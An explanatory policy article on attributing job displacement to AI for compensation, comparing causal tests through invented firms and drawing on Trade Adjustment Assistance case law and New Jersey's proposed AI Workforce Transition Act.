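# Attributing job displacement to AI for the purpose of compensation

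## What an AI displacement program has to decide

Attributing job displacement to AI means determining whether AI caused a worker to lose a job, or what share of a group's job losses it caused. This matters to governments because some proposals would pay workers based on such a finding. Layoffs usually have several causes, such as falling sales, cheaper imports, earlier overhiring, and software that does part of the work. A program that pays for the losses AI caused has to separate its effect from those of the other causes. From 1962 to 2022, the United States made decisions of this kind about imports under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which gave income support and training to workers the government certified as displaced by trade.

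Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs the work that person did, so dismissal for misconduct does not count. Labor economists often define the term more narrowly. In *Job Loss, Displacement and AI*, Holzer (2024) limits it to people who had held the job for some minimum time, such as three years, and who lost it permanently when a workplace reorganized or closed. He writes that about a million American workers are normally displaced each year, usually because of automation or globalization. A program that adopted the three-year rule would exclude most junior staff.

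Attribution is a finding that AI caused a job loss or a share of job losses. It requires comparing what happened to workers or firms with what would have happened to them without AI. Economists call this second, unobserved outcome the counterfactual.

### Why pay according to cause

One argument comes from the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who wrote in 1939 that a government could tax the people who gain from lower tariffs and use the money to compensate those whose incomes fall, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Suppose cheaper imports are worth $100 million to consumers and cost domestic workers $30 million. Taxing the consumers $30 million and giving it to the workers would cover the workers' losses and still leave the consumers $70 million better off.

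The same reasoning applies to AI, with the companies and customers who profit from it in the consumers' place. But it shows only that the winners could afford to pay, not that they should or will. Compensating the right people also requires attribution. If the $30 million goes to everyone who lost a job that year, for any reason, the workers who lost out to imports recover only part of their losses unless the tax rises. Some current bills adopt only the taxing half of Kaldor's scheme. Senator Mark Kelly's press release, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), describes a trust fund that the companies gaining most from AI would finance, but the fund would support workers, jobseekers and communities generally.

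Politicians have more often supported compensation because people who expect it may resist the change less. John F. Kennedy proposed adjustment assistance alongside his push to cut tariffs, arguing that people hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact." Some evidence suggests that compensation can reduce resistance. Equitable Growth describes a study of the 2004 election by the political scientist Yotam Margalit, who found that voters punished the incumbent party more for job losses due to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the government had rejected a greater share of applicants for assistance. Using 25 years of data, Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with a stronger record of successful TAA petitions made fewer requests for tariff protection. They found no such reduction for rejected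 petitions. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You linked higher approval rates to a slightly lower vote for Donald Trump in 2016.

These studies compare places, and places where petitions succeed may differ in other ways, though Margalit tested and rejected the idea that approvals simply followed party lines. It is also less certain that the findings apply to AI, because governments negotiate tariff cuts and can offer compensation in return for support, whereas companies make most decisions to adopt AI. Manning (2025), in *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, nevertheless makes the consent argument for AI. He writes that continued progress "depends on broad social support," and cites a January 2025 survey in which 32% of Americans expressed concern that automation would eventually take their own job. He recommends that the Labor Department explore an assistance program for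 workers in high-risk occupations, with TAA as a partial model. By the 1970s, however, American unions were calling TAA "burial insurance" because they thought it a poor substitute for keeping the jobs.

Equitable Growth describes adjustment programs as responses to losses that do serious damage, fall on an identifiable group, and last. Job displacement often causes such losses. Holzer notes that many older displaced workers never return to formal employment, and that earnings losses of 20–30% are not uncommon among those who do go back to work. When the losses cluster in one region, they also hurt people who kept their jobs, because public finances weaken and communities decline.

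This argument supports helping all displaced workers at least as well as it supports helping those displaced by AI. It favors payment by cause only if workers displaced by AI fare worse than other people who lose their jobs, or if their losses are concentrated in the same places. Job losses from trade did have some unusually harsh effects of this kind. It is too early to know whether losses from AI will, and Holzer thinks AI's effects may be larger overall than those of Chinese import competition but less concentrated on one group or region. The case for paying by cause therefore rests mostly on the other two arguments, Kaldor's and the political one. A government that cares mainly about hardship has reason to consider a cause-neutral program, which pays displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs.

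### How AI can cost jobs at one firm

Marlow Claims, an invented company, processes claims and answers telephones for small insurers. It employed 200 people in January 2025 and 113 by December 2026. AI was involved in every stage of the decline, but in different ways.

Marlow first bought a tool that reads claim forms and drafts decision letters, then laid off 20 of its 80 claims processors. Most people have this kind of case in mind when they talk about losing a job to AI, since a machine now does work that the processors used to do. The other 60 processors stayed. Holzer says that, in general, when AI replaces tasks that are only a minor part of a job, employers may well keep and retrain the worker. Marlow also made cuts because it had hired too many processors in 2023 for a contract that fell through. It would have laid off eight of the 20 even without the tool.

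Next it reorganized its software team around coding assistants, and ten people became six. *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026), an opinion article on the website of the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), describes the first losses in almost the same way, with a manager asking why ten people cannot be six. One of the four who left Marlow's team was a coordinator. No AI tool did her work, but her job had existed because nine programmers needed coordinating, and the six who remained could manage by themselves. A program that compensated only people whose own tasks AI can perform would reject her claim.

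In January 2026 Marlow cut 15 telephone agents because its managers expected an AI voice system to be ready by summer. The system failed its trials. Callers now wait longer, and no machine has done the agents' work. A program has to decide whether people who lost their jobs to a forecast about AI qualify for compensation. Requiring that AI actually perform the work would leave these agents with nothing, but accepting the employer's belief as enough would mean relying largely on what the employer says it believed.

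Marlow also signed a computing contract for $600,000 a year and closed its six-person training department to pay for it. Nobody thought that AI could train the staff. The company could still have used the trainers' work but chose to spend the money on computing, so these layoffs are a borderline case both of displacement and of AI as the cause. Real companies rarely make these distinctions when they announce layoffs. Brookings reports that Meta laid off 8,000 employees in May 2026 and cited a pivot to artificial intelligence. "Pivot" could mean that AI was already doing the work, that Meta expected it to do so soon, or that Meta needed cash to buy computing.

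Marlow made its largest cut, 30 people, after an insurer moved its business to a start-up that handles claims with AI and very few staff. Marlow's books show a lost contract, which looks the same as ordinary weak demand, and the start-up holds the evidence that AI was behind the loss. Import competition works in the same way, so of all Marlow's layoffs, these most resemble the ones TAA was built to handle.

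Finally, 12 people retired or resigned and Marlow did not replace them, because the remaining staff could cover the work with AI tools. In total, Marlow laid off 75 people and left 12 vacancies unfilled. The vacancies are lost jobs, but they displaced nobody. The people who lost out are the applicants Marlow would have hired. Many of them are probably young, and they have no way of knowing they would have got the job.

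### Three questions that need different evidence

People arguing about AI and jobs often treat three questions as one: how many jobs AI has removed from the economy, whether AI caused a particular firm's layoffs, and whether it caused a particular worker to lose their job.

An economy-wide count has to set jobs gained elsewhere against Marlow's 87 missing jobs. The start-up that took Marlow's client hired ten people, so the economy lost at most 20 jobs when that contract moved, although 30 people lost theirs. Partnership on AI's *Step 2*, a guide to assessing AI's effects on jobs, explains that when productivity gains are large and reach consumers, their extra spending creates demand for labor elsewhere, perhaps enough to make up for the original loss. When the gains are small, or the company keeps them, this does not happen. Economists therefore need data from many firms and occupations,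 and a counterfactual for all of them together. A compensation program has to decide whether to count net job losses or people displaced, because net employment could hold steady while AI displaced a great many people.

Economy-wide attribution is hard even in hindsight. American manufacturing lost about five million jobs between 2000 and 2010, and Holzer attributes the decline to both robots and Chinese imports, two causes that overlapped in time.

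Evidence about a single firm, unlike national evidence, includes purchase orders, budgets, customers' letters and the date a tool went into use. The two kinds of evidence can point to different conclusions without either being wrong. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, wrote in October that widespread AI-driven unemployment had not yet materialized. That could be true even if AI accounted for most of the layoffs at Marlow. Employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role, which makes asking them an unreliable shortcut. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* describes "AI washing," in which companies try to please shareholders by attributing layoffs to AI when they were made for other reasons. It also notes that Epic Games made a point of denying that AI was behind its layoffs of more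 than 1,000 people.

Suppose an investigator correctly finds that AI caused 12 of Marlow's 20 processor layoffs. The program still has to decide which 12 workers lost their jobs to AI. If the company would otherwise have let its newest processors go first, the eight most recent hires would have lost their jobs anyway, and the 12 with longer service lost theirs to AI. If it would have used performance ratings, the eight would be different people. Marlow never had to choose only eight people to lay off, so no document records whom it would have chosen. For some workers, it may be impossible to determine whether AI caused the layoff, however thorough the investigation, and a program then needs a rule for paying people under uncertainty.

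### Where policy stands in December 2026

The U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to certify new workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the American program with the most experience of such findings, since a termination clause took effect on July 1, 2022. Petitions kept arriving. The department's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025) counted 1,147 of them in March 2025, covering 192,296 workers, and the department could not investigate any of these petitions. A House bill, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), went to the Ways and Means Committee on March 4, 2026, and the official record lists no later action.

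TAA in its old form would have done little for Marlow's staff, because it covered job losses from causes such as competing imports and production moved abroad. Before the program expired, Senator Gary Peters proposed extending it to automation, according to an OnLabor blog article by Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student. Dunn suggests an "AI Adjustment Assistance" program modeled on TAA.

Congress has mostly considered measures other than compensation. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviewed bills from the year to mid-March 2026 and found six that explicitly addressed AI's effects on work, mainly by seeking better data and supporting training. GovAI doubts that some of the measurement these bills call for, including attributing layoffs to AI, can be done reliably. The emphasis on training had changed little by late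 October, when CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) described many of the recent bills in similar terms. Private money is also going to training. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that RAISE US, a new nonprofit whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, had more than $500 million in initial funding for education and training.

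Two Senate bills from the second half of 2026 would go further in helping workers, and both avoid the question of cause. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would pay for training and limited transition assistance. Workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or primary cause of the disruption, and the Labor Secretary would set priorities using indicators such as unemployment claims, wage records, hiring trends and exposure to AI. Senator Ron Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. According to Blake, benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. Wyden presents the bill as preparation for AI job losses, but the longer benefits depend on the unemployment rate, and AI could close many firms like Marlow without raising the rate that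 far.

New Jersey's proposed Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act would add 26 weeks of unemployment benefits for people displaced by AI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. Someone would have to decide which claimants lost their jobs because of AI. The bill is not law, and no government appears to be paying workers based on such a finding.

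The closest existing program is the AI Dividend, a small charitable scheme run by two American nonprofits. It began paying in March 2026. According to an article that BIEN (2026) excerpted, it gives $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 people who have lost "pay, jobs, or opportunities to AI." This is much broader than displacement and might include the applicants whom Marlow never hired. Staff at one of the nonprofits, the AI Commons Project, assess each applicant's eligibility, according to a newsletter passage that the forum user porcoesphino reposted. The organizers hoped to distribute $3 million during 2026, with help from the large AI companies. They started with $300,000, enough for 25 people at $12,000 each.

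## Choosing the legal test of causation

A law that compensates people who lost their jobs "because of AI" needs to specify how it treats layoffs with more than one cause. It could require AI to be the only cause, the largest cause, or just one of several. Legislators usually settle this in a few words in the definition of an eligible worker. A program could pay everybody or nobody on the same facts, depending on that wording.

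### Five tests

Sole cause is the strictest test. The official must find that AI alone caused the job loss, so evidence of any other cause, such as a weak quarter, defeats the claim. Very few layoffs would meet this test.

A main-cause test allows a layoff to have other causes, but AI must be the main one. "Main" can mean larger than any other single cause or larger than all the others combined. If AI accounts for 40% of a layoff and two other causes account for 30% each, AI meets the first definition but not the second. Under either definition, the official needs a common scale to compare causes as different as a new tool and a lost customer.

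A but-for cause is one without which the job loss would not have happened. Under this test, the official asks whether the worker would still have the job if the employer had not used AI. If so, AI counts as a cause, however small its part, and the official does not have to rank it against other causes. The test is hard to apply because the official has to work out what the employer would have decided without AI.

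Under the substantial contributing cause test, AI must have played a real part in the decision, and one large enough to matter. The official doesn't need to determine whether the job would have survived without AI, but has to decide how much is "substantial." California's SB 951, a bill on layoff notices, uses a similar phrase, "in whole or in substantial part."

The loosest test is whether AI contributed to the job loss at all. Layoffs from a closed department would arguably meet it if the company had saved a few hours a week with AI before the closure. If most large employers use AI somewhere in their business, a program with this test would pay nearly everyone they lay off.

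These tests run roughly from strict to loose, though the but-for test fits the order badly. A minor cause can meet it by changing the decision, and a major cause can fail it because something else would have had the same result.

### One layoff under every test

Halden Freight, another invented company, lays off 100 of its 400 office staff in one announcement. It gives three reasons: falling sales, a new AI tool for billing and customer queries, and a merger that left it with duplicate departments. An investigator with full access to the records concludes that lower sales removed the need for 45 jobs, the AI tool for 30 and the merger for 25.

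AI was neither the sole nor the main cause of this layoff, because falling sales eliminated more jobs. Without the tool, Halden would have cut 70 people instead of 100, so 30 workers qualify under a but-for test. An official applying the substantial-cause test to the layoff as a whole would probably approve all 100, because AI caused nearly a third of the cuts.

These results depend on treating the layoff as a single event. Suppose instead that Halden's records tied each lost job to exactly one of the three reasons, and the official assessed the jobs one at a time. AI would then be the sole cause of 30 losses and have no part in the other 70, and all five tests would give the same answer. The choice of test matters when several causes contribute to the same loss, or when nobody can separate the causes afterwards.

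Now suppose the AI tool removed the need for only three of the 100 jobs. Three people would still qualify for compensation under the but-for test, but probably none would under the substantial-cause test. The substantial-cause test is therefore stricter in this case, although it is supposed to be the looser of the two.

Causes can also work together. Suppose falling sales gave Halden a reason to save money, only the AI tool allowed it to run the office with 100 fewer people, and the merger made no difference. If either the fall in sales or the tool had been missing, everyone would have stayed. AI and falling sales are then each a but-for cause of all 100 losses. Many real layoffs probably look like this, since managers search hardest for savings when money is short. If a government ran one program for AI and another for weak demand, both programs would be responsible for the same 100 people.

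The but-for test fails when an outcome is what lawyers call overdetermined, meaning that either of two causes would have been enough to produce it. Suppose all 100 people worked in one billing office. Halden's merger partner had a billing center with room for all the work, and the AI tool could also do all of it, so either was reason enough to close the office. Without AI, the office would still have closed because of the merger, and without the merger, it would still have closed because of AI. Under the but-for test, therefore, neither one caused the job losses.

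| Test | AI removed 30 of the 100 jobs | AI removed 3 of the 100 jobs | AI and falling sales were both needed | AI or the merger was enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main cause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| But-for cause | 30 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Substantial contributing cause | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Any contribution | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Workers who would qualify as displaced by AI, treating the layoff as one event.*

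Tort law has a standard example of the same problem, in which two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Courts have generally refused to let both people escape liability, sometimes by asking whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

It is less obvious that a compensation program should follow them. Nobody at Halden did anything wrong, and the billing clerks would be out of work even if AI did not exist. There is a fair case for refusing the clerks if the aim is Kaldor's, to make AI's winners repay what AI cost other people. Refusing them seems harder to justify if the aim is to keep public support for the technology, since they watched AI take over their work. Paying them is also more practical, because the official can check that the AI tool is doing the billing but cannot directly check whether the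 merger partner would have closed the office as planned.

The but-for test also depends on timing. Suppose a company closed an office in March because of an AI tool, but a merger would have closed it in September anyway. AI is then a but-for cause of six months' unemployment, and a program could reasonably pay for those six months. If the merger was only a vague possibility, it should not reduce the workers' compensation.

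### How two wordings changed Trade Adjustment Assistance

TAA has used both a main-cause test and a contributing-cause test, with very different results. When the U.S. Congress created TAA in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, workers had to show that imports were rising "in major part" because of concessions in trade agreements, and that those imports were "the major factor" in their unemployment. Officials had understood "major" to mean greater than all other factors combined, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United Glass and Ceramic Workers of North America v. Marshall* (1978). Workers would often fail this test if their factory had aging equipment and weak demand as well as cheap foreign competitors, or if foreign competitors had grown for reasons unrelated to tariffs.

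Equitable Growth reports that workers and firms filed 26 applications in the first six-plus years, and the government approved none. Yet in a 1962 speech in the Congressional Record, a supportive senator had welcomed the same phrase, "in major part," as a concession in the bill's provisions for whole industries. The senator argued that it made clear that trade agreements need not be the sole cause of injury. For workers, at least, the change from sole cause to main cause was too small to help.

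Besides the law's wording, Equitable Growth blames the Tariff Commission, which judged the petitions, for reading the law even more strictly than its text required, and the Kennedy and Johnson White Houses for neglecting the program. The first approvals came in November 1969, and the commission then took a more liberal approach under the same law.

In 1974 Congress dropped the test's link to trade agreements and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. The statute defined this as being an important cause, though "not necessarily more important than any other cause." From 1975 to 1981 the government certified 1.3 million workers.

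Other changes contributed to that increase. In the same law, Congress raised benefits and required decisions within 60 days. About half the certifications came in 1980. The approval rate then dropped from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982, which Equitable Growth links to the Reagan administration's stricter approach to claims. A looser test probably made it possible to pay many people, but the number paid still depended heavily on the officials applying the test.

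Congress never specified how large a cause must be to satisfy the word "importantly." The Senate committee wrote that a cause must be "significantly more than de minimis," meaning well above trivial, and rejected any fixed percentage as unrealistic. The D.C. Circuit did not set a percentage either, though it upheld a refusal where customers who had switched to imports accounted for less than 8% of the sales surveyed.

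The committee also wrote that the program should not cover jobs that would have been lost regardless of the level of imports, for example because of technological change. In effect, this added a but-for condition to the contributing-cause test. If one of the causes of Halden's overdetermined closure were imports rather than the AI tool, the committee's reading would exclude all 100 clerks.

A program for AI could not just replace "imports" with "AI" in the 1974 test, because workers also had to show that their firm's sales or production had fallen in absolute terms. *Former Employees of Kleinerts, Inc. v. Herman* (Court of International Trade, 1999) lists this as one of three requirements. Showing that the firm would have sold more without imports was not enough, a point at issue in *Morristown Magnavox Former Emp. v. Marshall*. The requirement made some sense for imports, which hurt workers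 by taking their employer's customers, but a company that replaces staff with AI can keep its sales steady or increase them. Marlow's claims processors would have failed this requirement even with conclusive evidence that the tool had taken over their work.

### New Jersey's proposed test

The New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* (A5316, 2026) lets workers qualify under either of two causal tests. It defines an "AI-displaced worker" as a state resident who involuntarily lost a job where an employer's adoption, expansion or material modification of an AI system was "a but-for cause or a substantial contributing cause" of the elimination, reduction or restructuring of the worker's position.

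Because the definition joins the two tests with "or", it covers more workers than either test alone. Halden's billing clerks would qualify because AI was a substantial cause of the closure, even though it was not a but-for cause. If AI removed three jobs out of 100, those three workers would qualify under the but-for test, provided someone could identify them. Marlow's coordinator would probably qualify too, since AI led to the restructuring that eliminated her position, even though no AI tool took over her work.

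The 30 people at Marlow who lost their jobs when a client moved to an AI start-up would have more trouble. The definition refers to "an employer's" use of AI, which could conceivably include a competitor's. But the bill defines an employer as one with at least 100 employees in the state, and the start-up has very few staff. The threshold also appears to exclude everyone at a small company.

Certified workers could get 26 weeks of unemployment benefits beyond the standard maximum, but only for weeks when they were enrolled in an approved credential program, apprenticeship or employer retraining scheme. Those who took a lower-paid job could instead be eligible for wage insurance, which would cover half the difference in pay, up to $400 a week for 52 weeks. Certified workers could also get training grants of up to $6,000 a year for two years.

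Workers would apply individually to the Division of Wage and Hour Compliance in the state labor department, which would have 30 days to decide on a complete application. Anyone it refused could appeal to the labor commissioner within another 30 days.

In two situations, the division would have to apply a rebuttable presumption, treating AI as the cause of the job loss unless evidence showed otherwise. The first is when the employer has filed an advance notice of AI-related cuts that lists the worker's job classification. The second is when, within the 24 months before the job loss, the employer adopted an AI system performing "functions substantially identical to those of the worker's position." Other workers could still apply, but they would need other evidence that AI was a but-for or substantial cause.

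The presumptions could matter more than the definition. If the division decided that Marlow's claims tool performs substantially the same functions as the processors, all 20 people laid off would benefit from the presumption. That includes the eight whom Marlow would have let go anyway, because nobody can identify them.

A separate provision could bypass much of this. If the commissioner found that AI had displaced 15% of a sector's workforce within 24 months, workers in that sector would immediately become eligible for the extra benefits. The provision does not specify whether each worker would still need individual certification. To make that finding, the commissioner would still have to estimate how many of the sector's job losses were due to AI.

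The money for the extra weeks would come from a new AI Displacement Account, which would receive 15% of the annual revenue of an existing state workforce fund. To free up that 15%, the bill would cut the share for displaced workers in general from 25% to 12%, and the commissioner's discretionary share from 5% to 3%. Companies that adopt AI would pay nothing extra into the account unless they were penalized for giving late notice or none. This is almost the reverse of Kaldor's scheme. Much of the cost would fall on people who lost their jobs for other reasons, which makes it more important to distinguish them correctly from people displaced by AI.

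Assemblyman William Moen introduced the bill on June 23, 2026, and it went to the Assembly Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *A 5316* (2026), lists no later action. MultiState identifies S4458 as the Senate companion, and *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill* (Bergeron, 2026) reported in September that Senator Andrew Zwicker was promoting it. If the bill became law, its notice rule would start after 180 days, and the act would expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it.

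### Layoffs made in expectation of AI

Marlow dismissed 15 telephone agents in January 2026. AI never did their work, but they might still have their jobs if Marlow's managers had not believed that the voice system would soon do it.

TAA offers limited guidance here. The 1962 and 1974 laws both covered workers threatened with job loss as well as those who had already lost their jobs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021), a threatened layoff counted as beginning on the date when officials could reasonably have predicted that it was imminent. But imports had to have increased already. TAA therefore covered future layoffs only when their cause was already present, whereas Marlow's agents were laid off because of something that never arrived.

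Under New Jersey's definition, the agents' claim would depend on how "adoption" is interpreted, because the Legislature's text does not define it. They would have a case if signing a contract or starting a trial counts as adoption, but not if adoption requires putting a working system into use. The presumption for substantially identical functions would not help them, because it applies only if the employer had already adopted an AI system that performs the work when the job loss occurred. Even a voice system that worked perfectly from June would have come too late for agents dismissed in January.

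The presumption based on an employer's notice would cover workers in the job classifications listed in the notice, even if the AI system later failed. An employer must file a notice at least 90 days before introducing an AI system that it "reasonably anticipates" will eliminate, reduce or materially restructure 25 or more positions within 12 months. Marlow's voice system was expected to replace only 15 people, so it would not have required a notice on its own. Workers at a larger company that made the same mistake could therefore be much better placed to claim.

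There is a good argument for covering the agents. A cause has to come before its effect, and the managers' belief that the system would work came before the layoff. The system's failure in the summer cannot change why Marlow laid the agents off in January. The relevant counterfactual is what Marlow would have done if its managers had not expected the system to work.

The objection is that beliefs are easy to claim and hard to check. A program could reduce this problem by requiring evidence of a commitment that predates the layoff. The New Jersey bill already uses a similar test for reporting. Employers that have filed notices must also report the jobs they plan to create, change or eliminate because of AI, but only where they have made the investment decision, signed the contract or begun implementation. Applied to compensation, this rule would cover Marlow's agents if the company had signed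 the contract for the voice system before it dismissed them. It would exclude a layoff that an executive justified only with a general remark about where the technology was heading.

A but-for test can also include job losses that are loosely connected to AI in ways other than expectation. Marlow's six trainers would have kept their jobs if the company had not signed its computing contract. If that contract counts as expanding an AI system, the trainers satisfy New Jersey's definition, even though AI did not do their work and was never going to. A legislature that wants to exclude them has to specify how AI must have led to the loss, for example by taking over work or reducing the need for it, because changing the strength of the causal test would not be enough.

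### Who should have to prove it

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so changing who bears it can matter as much as changing the test. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program, and the evidence shows that AI displaced 300 of them, did not displace another 300, and is inconclusive for the other 400. The program pays 300 people if workers have to prove that AI displaced them, and 700 if the government has to prove that it didn't. If AI in fact displaced half of the uncertain group, the first rule wrongly refuses 200 people (false exclusion) and the second wrongly pays 200 (false inclusion).

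Workers are badly placed to bear the burden of proving causation. A claims processor at Marlow knows what her work involved and roughly when the new tool arrived, but she has probably never seen the staffing plan, the business case for the tool or the contract that fell through in 2023. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) dealt with this problem by asking petitioners for a short form and requiring the Labor Department to investigate.

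Employers hold most of the evidence but may not use it. Under the New Jersey bill, the extra benefits would not come from the employer or affect its experience rating, the record of past claims that helps set its unemployment tax, so an employer would have little financial reason to spend time contesting a presumption in a worker's favor. The division would have to look for contrary evidence itself within 30 days, and the presumption would probably determine the outcome in many cases.

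The incentives change when the employer faces a fine. In industries that the state has designated as highly automated, the division could question a company if unemployment claims suggested a large layoff but the company had filed no notice. If the company failed to answer or to show that it had complied, the division would presume a violation. The company could then escape the penalty by showing that the job losses came "solely" from factors independent of AI. This is close to an any-contribution test with the burden of proof on the employer, and is much harder to meet than showing that AI was not a substantial cause.

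A better rule would ask each side for the evidence it can supply. Workers would show their job, the date they lost it and any AI system they knew had been introduced into their work. The employer would hand over its staffing plans, contracts and budgets from before the decision, and the agency would weigh them. If an employer withheld its records, the agency would resolve the uncertainty in the worker's favor. The New Jersey presumptions give workers a similar starting point, but the bill's certification section does not require employers to produce the documents that could confirm or defeat a claim.

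## Certifying groups of workers: the record of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Group certification let TAA avoid much of the difficulty of proving why one person lost a job. If the Labor Department found that trade had contributed importantly to layoffs at a firm, or in one part of a firm, everyone laid off there could apply for benefits. The department still had to separate the effects of trade from those of recession, new technology and bad management. Its decisions are the best available evidence of how well a government agency can do that.

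### How a petition worked

Under the 2015 law, the last full version, a group of workers or their union, employer or state could file a petition, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The department sent the employer questions about its business and its layoffs, and sometimes surveyed the employer's customers to find out whether they had switched to imports. It first had to establish that a significant number of the workers had lost their jobs or were about to, or had seen their hours and pay fall by more than a fifth. It then had to connect those losses to trade, usually in one of these ways:

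- Competing imports had risen, the firm's own sales or production had fallen, and the imports had contributed importantly to both the decline and the job losses.
- The firm had moved the work to another country, or had started buying competing goods or services from a foreign supplier. Its sales did not have to fall.
- The firm was a supplier to another firm whose workers already had a certification, or did further work on that firm's products. The certified firm had to account for at least 20% of its business, or the loss of that business had to have contributed importantly to the layoffs.

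From 2002, the Department of Labor had 40 days to decide a petition, according to the Court of International Trade's judgment in *Former Employees of BMC Software, Inc. v. United States Secretary of Labor* (Ridgway, 2006). Workers whose petition failed had 30 days to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to the court.

A certification could cover layoffs from as early as one year before the petition until two years after the decision. Suppose workers at Marlow Claims petitioned under the same rules on March 1, 2026, and won certification 40 days later. It could cover layoffs from March 1, 2025 to April 10, 2028. Someone laid off in early 2028 could use it even if an ordinary lost contract had caused the layoff.

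Each worker in the group then applied for benefits at a local job center. To receive weekly payments, a worker had to have worked for the firm for at least 26 of the 52 weeks before the layoff, qualify for state unemployment benefits, and enroll in approved training or obtain a waiver. The payments began when unemployment benefits ran out, and the two together could last up to 130 weeks. None of these conditions concerned trade, so once the department had certified a group, nobody had to decide whether imports had caused a particular member's layoff.

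At Marlow, AI caused 12 of the 20 processor layoffs, but no record shows which 12. A group certification would solve this problem by covering all 20. It would wrongly include eight workers, but the agency would avoid an inquiry that it probably could not complete. The 26-week rule would also admit many junior workers whom Holzer's narrower definition of displacement leaves out.

### Weighing imports against other causes

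Congress had refused to define "important cause" by a percentage, so investigators needed another way to judge the importance of imports. The D.C. Circuit examined their method in its 1978 ruling on a sheet-glass plant in Mount Vernon, Ohio, which PPG Industries had closed two years earlier. Car makers and builders were buying less glass because of a recession, and float glass, a newer product, was replacing the sheet glass the plant made. The unions argued that imports were another important cause of the closure.

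The department looked for customers who had bought less from the plant and more imported glass. Its second survey covered 21 customers, who had accounted for 21.5% of the plant's sales in 1974. Those who had switched to imports accounted for only 1.6% of the plant's sales, or about 7% of the sales surveyed. The others had turned to American suppliers, cut back on all their purchases, or bought more from Mount Vernon.

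This method counts only direct losses. Suppose cheap foreign glass had forced a large American producer to cut its prices, and that producer had then taken customers from Mount Vernon. Imports would have caused the plant's loss, but the survey would show a switch to an American supplier. The calculation also weighted each customer by how much it bought from the plant that year. One customer stopped buying from Mount Vernon in 1975, so it had zero weight in that year's figures even though its imports rose by 200%.

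The judges acknowledged these weaknesses but upheld the refusal. They wrote that they "would be hard pressed to suggest a better test," and that indirect effects would be extremely hard to trace when demand was falling anyway.

A similar survey of Marlow's clients would show that an insurer had moved its business to a start-up. The investigator in an import case would then need to know only where the new supplier's goods came from, but in an AI case would need to know how the start-up does its work, which the insurer may not know. Indirect losses would be as hard to trace as they were for glass. If the start-up's low prices forced an ordinary competitor to cut its own, and that competitor then took Marlow's clients, none of those clients would have bought anything from a company that uses AI.

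### Deciding who belongs to the group

The law allowed the department to certify workers at a firm or at "an appropriate subdivision" of it, but set no rule for choosing the subdivision. The same court decided a dispute about this on the day of the glass ruling. The United Auto Workers had petitioned on behalf of people who built full-size cars and subcompacts for the large American carmakers, and the department had judged each plant separately.

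At the General Motors plant in Wilmington, Delaware, employment on full-size cars fell by 15.3% between the 1974 and 1975 model years. GM had moved some Chevrolet production to Canada, closed certain American plants, and concentrated the remaining Chevrolet work in others, including Wilmington. Imports of Chevrolets therefore rose, but Wilmington's Chevrolet output also rose, by 44%. The plant was making fewer Buicks, which did not face competing imports, so the Department of Labor refused the workers' claim. The union wanted the department to consider together all the plants that made an affected model, because Chevrolet production across those plants had fallen.

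In *UAW v. Marshall*, Judge Leventhal (1978) sent the case back because the department had not explained why it had to judge plant by plant. As he described the trade-off, a larger unit covers more workers whom imports did not displace, while a smaller one excludes more workers whom imports did displace.

How officials classified products mattered too. The department denied certification to workers at GM's plant in South Gate, California, when it classified the Monza as a "luxury small" car. After reconsidering the claim, it classified the Monza as a subcompact and certified the workers.

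Choosing which group of workers to certify may be harder for AI job losses than for trade, because one tool can affect the same occupation at many sites. At Marlow, certifying the claims department would cover 20 people. Certifying the whole company would cover all 75 people it laid off, including the six trainers, and anyone else it laid off in the next two years. A program could instead certify one occupation within a firm. That would probably suit AI job losses better than certifying a building, but it would exclude the software team's coordinator, since no AI tool did her work.

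The program also has to decide whether contractors belong to the group. The U.S. Department of Labor (2020) adopted a rule allowing staffing agency workers to be members even if the certification did not mention them. AI could make this question common, since a company can cut agency staff without announcing layoffs of its own.

### Whether software counted as an "article"

Before Congress extended TAA to service workers in 2009, most petitioners had to show that they produced an "article." This requirement caused years of litigation once companies began moving software work abroad.

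BMC Software, a Houston company, laid off workers in August 2003. Four of them petitioned that December and attached a newspaper report that the company was adding jobs in India and Israel. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Notice of Revised Determination On Remand* explains that the department denied the petition in January because the workers developed software and so did not produce an article.

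The department held that software had to be tangible to count as an article, so a program sold off the shelf on disks could qualify, but the same program sent over a network could not. It relied partly on the tariff schedule, which describes the goods that enter the country, and pointed out that customs officials do not inspect electronic information. In another case, it refused to certify garment workers whose employer sent out their clothing patterns only by email.

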